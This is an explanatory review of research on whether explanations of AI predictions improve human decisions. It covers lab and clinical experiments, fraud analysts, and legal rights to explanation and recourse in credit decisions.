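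### How much an explanation could add

Guo and colleagues start from a different question, which is how much room for improvement a task leaves. They describe a task in the language of decision theory. A person chooses an action $a$ without knowing the true state of the world $s$, such as whether an applicant will repay. A utility function $u(a,s)$ scores the result. An ideal decision-maker who knows only how common each state is will choose the one action that does best overall:

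$$R_{\varnothing} = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

One who also sees the details $x$ of each case, and knows exactly how they relate to the outcome, can choose the best action case by case:

$$R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid x]\Big]$$

The ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation. A method such as SHAP computes its explanation from the case and the model's prediction, so the explanation contains no information that was not already there. Guo and colleagues prove this formally:

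$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $Z$ is the explanation. An explanation can therefore improve a decision only because people are not ideal decision-makers. It may help them notice or use information they would otherwise miss, and $R_X$ limits how much this can help.

This leads to three measures of value. The table uses the example of a lender with 100 applicants, 80 of whom will repay. The lender scores a point for each correct decision, so approving everyone scores 80. An ideal decision-maker who sees the full applications scores 90.

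| Measure | Formula | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | $R_X - R_{\varnothing}$ | The most anyone could gain from the details of each case | 90 − 80 = 10 |
| Potential complementary value | $R_X - R_{A^H}$ | The part of that gain missing from people's decisions without explanations | 90 − 88 = 2 |
| Behavioural value | $B - B_{\neg \mathcal{E}}$ | The change in people's actual results when they receive explanations | 86 − 85 = 1 |

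$R_{A^H}$ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees only what people decided without explanations and knows how far to trust those decisions. $B$ and $B_{\neg \mathcal{E}}$ are people's actual average scores with and without explanations. A gain of one point is small compared with the 10 points the task offers, but it is half of what remains if people's decisions without explanations already contain eight points' worth of information. The theoretic value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation method. Researchers can therefore calculate it before designing an explanation, and choose another task if it is close to zero.

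Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged beer and book reviews. Those without explanations had already used most of the information the explanations could directly provide, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. In the other, on fake hotel reviews, people did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that LIME identified as important raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

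The hotel experiment also included highlights on randomly chosen words, and these raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlights contain no information about how the model works or which reviews are fake. A likely reason for the gain is that the highlights made people follow the model more often, and the model was much better at the task than people were. LIME's highlights may have raised accuracy more than random ones did, but the uncertainty ranges for the two overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish this.

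Guo and colleagues argue, against Fok and Weld, that an explanation could help without making the answer verifiable, by leading people to use their own knowledge better. For example, a doctor who sees that a model gave weight to a feature she considers irrelevant has a reason to rely more on her own examination, even though she hasn't verified the diagnosis. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman adds that the probability that a prediction is correct is directly useful to people, and finds it ironic that researchers often don't count it as explanation. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, a confidence score did as well as the explanations.

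The two theories are more useful together than alone. Guo and colleagues can calculate that a difficult maze leaves people a lot of room to improve, but their measures don't predict whether drawing a path will help. Fok and Weld's theory does, but it is less useful for tasks such as lending, where nobody can verify the answer at the time and an explanation can at best make a correct decision more likely.

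Estimating the ideal score is also difficult when cases contain images or long texts, because a calculation that uses too much detail can make perfect decisions look possible by chance. Guo and colleagues deal with this by grouping similar cases. People may also know things that the data don't include, such as how ill a patient looks, and the researchers then have to estimate that knowledge from their decisions.

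### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, so it matters more whether their explanations inform people or only persuade them. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real entries to a social-impact competition. A language model's recommendations alone improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations and less likely to challenge wrong ones, but did not improve their decisions.

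*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of explanations depends on the task. The first version, from April 2026, described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations make people more confident in an AI and more reliant on it without consistently making them more accurate. The August revision concludes more cautiously that different tasks call for different kinds of help.

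One of their experiments used visual puzzles in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern. A hundred university students received different kinds of help, and the AI's answer was right for six of the ten puzzles. Seeing the answer improved accuracy substantially, but adding a language model's explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities for each option brought no significant further gain. When the AI was wrong, the students who saw probabilities gave the right answer most often. In the revision, however, the difference between the groups on this measure was not significant (p = .055, just above the usual threshold of .05), and with so few students in each group the result is weak evidence either way.

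In a smaller experiment, 27 students solved similar puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. The analysis covered cases in which a student had first disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%. The students' initial confidence mattered more than the explanation. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own, but only 36% when most sure.

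Explanations did much better on LSAT questions. Eighty students took part, and the AI was again right six times out of ten. Students who saw the language model's explanations were the most accurate and recovered best from its errors, ahead of those who saw the model's probabilities or experts' explanations. The probabilities were a weak comparison because the model often gave wrong answers a probability close to 100%.

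Cohen and colleagues suggest that written arguments suit written problems better than visual puzzles, where readers have to translate the argument back into shapes. This fits the verification theory, since readers can check each step of an argument against the question. But Fok and Weld had classed the expert explanations in the earlier LSAT experiment as not allowing verification. Unless researchers decide in advance which explanations people can check, they can make the theory fit either result. The visual and LSAT experiments also used different models and explanations, so the kind of task may not explain why their results differed.

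Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may use this text to check the result. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting this reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems, and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six formats. They then inserted a single mistake into some of the solutions. Fifty people looked for mistakes and reported which format they liked best.

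| Format | Preferred it | Saw a mistake in a correct solution | Located the inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little or no reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its use | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

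The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding mistakes. Participants rated the format that used a series of smaller problems best for locating errors, but it produced the most false alarms. Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both measures.

The false-alarm figures are less certain than they look because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study. The gap between 7.7% and 20.8% may amount to about three answers. The gaps in locating mistakes are larger. Lim and colleagues also measured whether people could find a mistake in the reasoning, which doesn't guarantee a better final decision, since a person may spot a wrong step and still not know the right answer.

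### An experiment that could settle the matter

Researchers could use a single experiment to establish whether a particular explanation helps people with a particular task, but not whether explanations help in general. They would choose a task on which people and the model are about equally accurate, and calculate beforehand how much useful information people's decisions still lack. They would randomly assign people to four groups.

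| What the group sees | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction | Provides the baseline |
| The prediction and a tested confidence score | Checks whether a simpler display works as well |
| The prediction and the real explanation | Measures the effect of the explanation |
| The prediction and a sham explanation, such as random highlights | Checks whether anything that looks like an explanation has the same effect |

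The confidence score would have to be reliable, so that about 70% of the predictions marked "70%" are right. The researchers would report separately how often people rejected wrong predictions and how often they rejected right ones, as well as how long people took to decide. To test Fok and Weld's theory too, the researchers could add a group whose explanations are easier to check, such as the routes to all three exits of the maze, and publish in advance how they expect that group to perform.

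Such an experiment would need nearly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. About 400 in each group would be enough for an effect of 0.2, which is perhaps the smallest that would justify the cost of building explanations into a system.

If the real and sham explanations raised accuracy by the same amount, the real one would only be persuading people. To aid judgement, it would have to help people catch more of the model's errors without rejecting more of its right answers, and do so better than the confidence score does.

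## What happens when doctors and fraud analysts are given explanations

Many of the people in those experiments were students or volunteers recruited online. Professionals might use explanations better, because they know enough to notice when an explanation makes no sense. Some regulators rely on this idea in guidance that asks developers of medical AI to include explanations so that doctors can catch a model's errors.

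### Catching a faulty model

Researchers tested that safeguard between April 2022 and January 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, and for three of those six the model was systematically biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with image-based explanations.

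Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the model added to or subtracted from that figure, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have undone more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse. Clinicians who saw the biased model's explanations still did much worse than they had with no AI at all. The result fits the doubts Ghassemi and colleagues raised in 2021 about explaining single predictions to doctors.

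### Lay people and physicians diagnosing skin disease

Ghassemi also worked on a larger comparison of people with different amounts of medical knowledge, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to decide whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of each person's 12 photographs. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. The first of these groups saw a GradCAM heat map, the second saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and the third read text written by the language model GPT-4V.

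With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The change depended on what people saw and whether the AI was right.

| What people saw | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

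The written explanations mainly made people follow the AI more, although they look best in the first column. When the AI was wrong, these explanations lowered accuracy significantly more than the prediction alone did. Overall, the four groups did not differ significantly.

GPT-4V wrote a justification for whatever diagnosis a separate image classifier had predicted, so its text could sound reasonable even when the prediction was wrong. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the two halves of the mole did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but a lay person can't judge how much of it is worrying. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, the written explanations had their clearest advantage over heat maps and similar images among those rated low quality. *The benefits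 of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. The physicians typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of a wide range of skin diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, while seeing it with a written explanation raised it by only 17.7 points.

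Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. But DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out that the 8.1-point gap was not significant (p = .268). The interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, so the result does not establish that the explanations hurt physicians. The explanations did help physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI.

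Wrong predictions barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that expertise protected them. The difficulty of the task may also explain it, because the physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy and could not fall much further, whereas the lay people started at almost 70%.

The comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians is a better test of expertise. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. However, this definition doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge. A student who ignored the AI's wrong advice but then guessed the wrong disease would also count as deferential. Expertise probably helps people resist bad advice, but the physicians may be less immune than they appeared. The biased model badly misled the hospital clinicians in the respiratory-failure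 experiment, who were also professionals.

### Explanations a radiologist can check

Radiologists did better with written explanations in another experiment. In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reported results from 101 US radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each typed in diagnoses for 20 real cases, which combined a short description with a CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone, and the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

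- a single diagnosis, with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

The step-by-step group scored 12.2 points higher than the group without AI, 7.2 points higher than the group with a single diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points higher than the group with the list. Neither the single diagnosis nor the list significantly improved scores compared with working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists work out when to trust the AI.

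But the format also changed GPT-4's diagnoses. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye socket and others in her liver. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had started in the eye and spread. Its list of five didn't include melanoma. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without, a difference of one case in 20. If the two formats otherwise succeeded on the same cases, this difference could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

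Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. In a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. They also looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, the radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. This comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, so it could miss a real benefit.

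When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the radiologists followed the AI 80.0% of the time with the list, 30.6% with a single diagnosis and 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning helped them reject errors far more than the list did, but no more than a single diagnosis. They accepted correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning contained mistakes and 90.8% when it was sound. These figures come from different cases, but they give little sign that the radiologists were checking each step.

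The list may have done harm by looking complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a doctor who sees five named possibilities is less likely to think of a sixth, such as the melanoma in the woman's eye.

Annotations on a scan are easier to check than a page of reasoning. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from 10 countries looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Every participant reviewed all 50 scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. Participants were compared with themselves, so differences in skill between groups couldn't distort the result. The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct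 advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

The trial that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026 appears to be the same experiment. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives the same numbers of people and scans. It adds that 50 participants were expert radiologists and that the AI was right about 80% of the scans. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (interval 1.49 to 2.28). Someone who is right 80% of the time without help would then be right about 88% of the time.

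This figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the prediction itself. It also leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong. Still, the improvement on difficult scans fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. A radiologist may overlook a small bleed in a large scan, but once an annotation marks it, she can check that spot and decide for herself. An annotation is less useful when the AI predicts no bleeding, because she would have to search the whole scan to confirm that.

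### Fraud detection under working conditions

Fraud analysts rarely have anything so easy to check. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues tested explanations on three professional analysts who reviewed online purchases for a large retailer, and reported that the explanations made the analysts more accurate. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new purchases, under conditions closer to the analysts' real job.

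| Feature of the experiment | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' options | Approve or reject | Approve, reject or pass to a senior analyst |
| Measure of success | Mainly accuracy | Money lost through wrong decisions, and time |
| Sham explanations | None | Random features, and irrelevant ones |
| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

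The new measure, percent dollar regret, reflects the fact that some errors cost more than others. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that rejecting an honest customer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future business, worth three times the sale. The expected loss on a $100 order is therefore $50 + $30 = $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, partly because it attracts more fraud. With those values the measure is

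$$\text{PDR} = \frac{0.8\,L + 3\,F}{4\,T}$$

where $L$ is the value of the legitimate orders that analysts reject, $F$ is the value of the fraudulent orders they approve, and $T$ is the value of all legitimate orders. The 4 in the denominator counts each legitimate order together with the customer's future business.

The analysts saw the details of each purchase and, in most conditions, the model's risk score. The real explanations highlighted the six most important features in red or green, depending on whether they pointed towards fraud or away from it.

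| Analysts saw | Money lost (PDR) | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP) | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% | 38.7% |
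| With random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The score made analysts much faster, but the explanations didn't significantly improve their decisions by any measure. TreeSHAP slowed them down by about 16 seconds per purchase and TreeInterpreter by about 14. With real explanations, the analysts were more confident and more satisfied with the information they had. When shown random features instead, they made similar decisions but felt less confident.

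Analysts had the highest accuracy in the table when they saw LIME's explanations, but they also lost the most money. They rejected fewer honest customers than they did with the score alone, which raised their accuracy, but they also let more fraud through. The differences in losses may be due to chance, but a study that reported only accuracy could have ranked LIME first.

The new measure can't be the whole reason for the different conclusion, because accuracy didn't improve significantly either. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it's unclear which mattered most. Practice or fatigue could also have affected the comparison, because the analysts saw purchases first without the score, then with the score, then with each explanation in turn. The researchers suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they reached the random ones.

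A study's comparison groups matter as much as its realism. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery better with a model and SHAP explanations than without help. The study did not test the model's predictions without explanations, so the predictions alone may have produced the improvement.

### When the advice appears

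Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's advice. Half made their own diagnosis first, then saw the advice and could change their minds. The other half saw the advice from the start and later reconsidered without it. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but in most conditions more people were deferential when the advice came first. Among physicians, the increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu calling this a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

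Doctors who give their own diagnosis before seeing an AI's advice may cling to it even when it is wrong. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in which over 300 medical professionals gave their own judgement first. Their accuracy rose by only 2 points after they saw the advice, and they ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite other research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. The best order may therefore depend on whether doctors are more likely to ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

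### How often the model is wrong

The harm from each kind of error depends partly on how often the model is right. In the brain-scan experiment, rejecting correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice, but the model was right four times as often as it was wrong. If a doctor rejects 15% of the correct advice on 40 scans and follows 40% of the wrong advice on another 10, she wrongly rejects advice six times and wrongly follows it four times. She looks too sceptical overall, although she is fairly easy to mislead when the model is wrong.

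Error rates also determine whether a persuasive explanation appears to help. For lay people in the skin experiment, a written explanation added 4.8 points to the benefit of the AI when it was right and 6.5 points to the harm when it was wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share $q$ of cases, the explanation changes overall accuracy by

$$4.8\,(1-q) - 6.5\,q$$

percentage points. With two errors in 12 cases this gives a gain of 2.9 points, matching the difference in the table. The gain disappears when the AI is wrong about 42% of the time, assuming people don't become more suspicious as errors become more common.

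The experiments in the next table all included people who saw the AI's answer with little or no explanation. The last column shows how much accuracy changed when people got an explanation or a fuller one.

| Experiment | Who decided | How often the AI was right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, biased model | Hospital clinicians | Deliberately biased | +2.3 points, not significant |
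| Skin photographs, written explanation | Lay people | 83% | +2.9 points, not significant |
| Skin photographs, written explanation | Primary care physicians | About 79% | −8.1 points, not significant |
| Radiology cases, step-by-step reasoning | Radiologists | 80%, or 75% with a single diagnosis | +7.2 points, significant |
| Online purchases, three methods | Fraud analysts | Score only, no yes-or-no answer | −1.3 to +1.0 points, not significant |

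The only significant gain came from the experiment in which the AI's accuracy improved along with the explanation. Averages can also hide differences between individuals. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, reports that some clinicians were better at estimating the age of a pregnancy from scans when given explanations, while others were worse.

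### Patients and months of use

None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary work. The fraud analysts said in interviews that they normally learn from feedback on their decisions, which the experiment didn't provide. With feedback, people might learn which explanations to distrust. They might also stop reading the explanations, especially if checking them takes time. In the brain-scan trial, even correct annotated advice did not significantly shorten the time taken to read scans, and a busy emergency department adds interruptions and fatigue.

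The medical experiments also stopped at the diagnosis. The doctors couldn't examine a patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might have corrected an error before it did harm. The researchers didn't measure what happened to patients either, so accuracy had to stand in for their health. As in fraud detection, accuracy is an imperfect substitute because every error counts the same, however much harm it does. Mistaking a mole for melanoma may lead to an unnecessary trip to a doctor, while mistaking melanoma for a mole may delay treatment for a dangerous cancer. Most of the lay people's improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles.

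## Whether explanations serve the people a decision affects

Doctors and fraud analysts usually get explanations from someone who wants them to decide well. A refused loan applicant gets an explanation from the lender, which may not want her to challenge the decision, and she usually can't check what it tells her.

### The moral case

In "The Right to Explanation", the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people affected by an institution's decisions should have a right to an explanation. She bases this right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which is roughly a person's ability to understand how an institution treats her and to act on her own behalf within it. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. Vredenburgh argues that protecting it requires explaining both how the institution's rules led to the decision and what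 justifies those rules. An applicant could use the first explanation to find a mistake in her record or plan her next application, and the second to object to the rule itself. Vredenburgh thinks institutions can provide both without too great a burden.

Vredenburgh's argument is about the applicant's ability to act for herself. An independent inspector might find mistakes more reliably than applicants can, but the inspector would be acting on her behalf. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, similarly distinguish two reasons for letting people contest court decisions made with AI. Contesting a decision can correct errors, and being able to do so respects people's dignity.

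Vredenburgh's argument supports only explanations that people can use in these ways. A lender doesn't respect the right if its explanation is false or leaves out what the applicant needs.

### What the law requires

Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) quotes the rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just tell the applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. Chung and colleagues think the rule excludes any black box whose main factors the lender can't isolate. In practice it may exclude few models, because a lender can run SHAP on almost any model and get a ranked list of features.

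The European dispute over a right to explanation arose from the wording of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but it mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, a nonbinding introductory passage. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Selbst and Powles argued that the regulation's rights, taken together, still required explanations in practice.

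The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The judges held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such an assessment works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The judges said the main purpose of this right is to let people state their view of the decision and contest it.

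Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

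CK's case also illustrates why people need to check explanations. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it weighted certain data about her equally, and the information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information didn't match the facts. An expert it appointed said that CK needed her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check all this, the company should also list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

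Two newer EU laws cover decisions in which a person is also involved. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, consumers can ask for a clear explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data. This applies from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The wording resembles the GDPR's, so *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR as an important guide to what these explanations should contain.

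The other law is the EU's AI Act. Its right to explanation, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. Systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for this right, and in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) it says the explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

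| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit | The specific principal reasons | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Decisions by automated means alone, with legal or similarly serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | In force |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | A clear explanation, and a review by a person | Applies from 20 November 2026 |
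| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly serious effects | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies from 2 August 2026, but see below |

Under *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, most of the AI Act, including Article 86, applies from 2 August 2026. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the sections on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new date for uses such as credit as 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so applicants may find it hard to use the right before that date in 2027.

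### Recourse for a refused applicant

An applicant may care less about contesting the decision than about recourse. The nearest counterfactual may not help her, because it can involve something she can't change. Ustun, Spangher and Liu addressed this problem in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), looking for the easiest change among those open to the person:

$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + a) = 1$$

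Here $x$ is the applicant's details, $a$ is a set of changes to them, and $f(x+a) = 1$ means the model would approve the changed application. The set $A(x)$ contains only changes she could make, so it can exclude becoming younger. For models that add up weighted inputs, the search also shows when no permitted change would work. A regulator could run it for everyone a lender refused and count how many have no way to qualify.

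Suppose that a lender calculates

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt}$$

with both amounts in units of €10,000, and approves anyone who scores at least 3. An applicant earns €30,000 and owes €15,000, so she scores 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. She needs another 1.5 points, and she could get them in many ways.

| What the lender could tell her | New income | New debt | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
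| Earn €7,500 more | €37,500 | €15,000 | 7.5 − 4.5 = 3 |
| Owe €5,000 less | €30,000 | €10,000 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Earn €3,000 more and owe €3,000 less | €33,000 | €12,000 | 6.6 − 3.6 = 3 |

All three statements are true, and the lender chooses which to report. If the applicant has a fixed salary but some savings, she could pay off €5,000 of her debt tomorrow, but she might give up if she hears only about income. A lender that already earns interest on that debt has a reason to mention income rather than the debt.

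A rule that the lender must report the smallest change wouldn't settle which change to report, because the answer depends on how the changes are measured. In euros, the €5,000 change in debt is smaller than the €7,500 change in income. But Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing each change by the feature's typical spread. If incomes typically vary by €20,000 and debts by €10,000, the change in income is 0.375 of its spread and the change in debt is 0.5, so the change in income is smaller.

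### Many explanations, and one party to choose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base a general objection on this freedom in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, in which the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposed interests. People can use an explanation to contest a decision or improve their chances only if it is correct. But a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its output, so whoever explains it has to choose among possible explanations. A lender can choose the one that is hardest to contest, and an outsider can't easily object because the alternatives are equally defensible.

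The lender also has little to lose from giving a bad explanation, because an applicant may deal with it only once. Bordt and colleagues point out that people who will deal with each other again have a reason to explain themselves honestly, since a bad explanation would make others trust them less.

The lender first chooses an explanation method, and different methods often give conflicting explanations. Even with one method, the lender can choose among many explanations. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person.

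The lender also chooses the model. On the same data, a model made of many decision trees was right 76% of the time, and a simpler one that adds up weighted inputs was right 74%. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked on the first model also worked on the second. A lender could therefore change the explanations it has to give by switching to a model that is about as accurate.

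A lender using feature attributions can also choose which group to compare the applicant with. The official commentary on the US credit rule accepts more than one way of finding the principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can look for the features on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. The table applies both methods to the same refusal, using invented averages for the two groups.

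| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Points lost on income | Points lost on debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | €40,000 | €14,000 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Applicants who only just passed | €32,000 | €11,000 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Income is the main reason in the first row and debt in the second, and neither answer is false. For a formula like this one, SHAP gives the same numbers with the signs reversed if it uses the same comparison group.

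These examples show that lenders can choose which explanation to give, but not how often they abuse that choice. The objection is weaker when an applicant wants recourse, because she needs only a change she can make that would work, not the one true reason for her refusal. Having 100 counterfactuals makes it more likely that one will suit her, provided that the lender tells her about it. The objection is stronger when an applicant suspects discrimination, because the reason she is looking for is the one the lender would most like to leave out.

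### True explanations of an unfair model

Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got her loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for a smaller loan. It doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. Many countries forbid lenders to use gender in this way.

Suppose a second lender uses the same credit formula but secretly subtracts 1.5 points from every woman's score. A woman who earns €30,000 and owes €10,000 scores 6 − 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the lender refuses her. A man with the same income and debt scores 3, so the lender approves him. If she asks why she was refused, the lender can truthfully say that she would have qualified with €7,500 more income or €5,000 less debt. The first applicant could have received the same answer from a lender that ignored gender.

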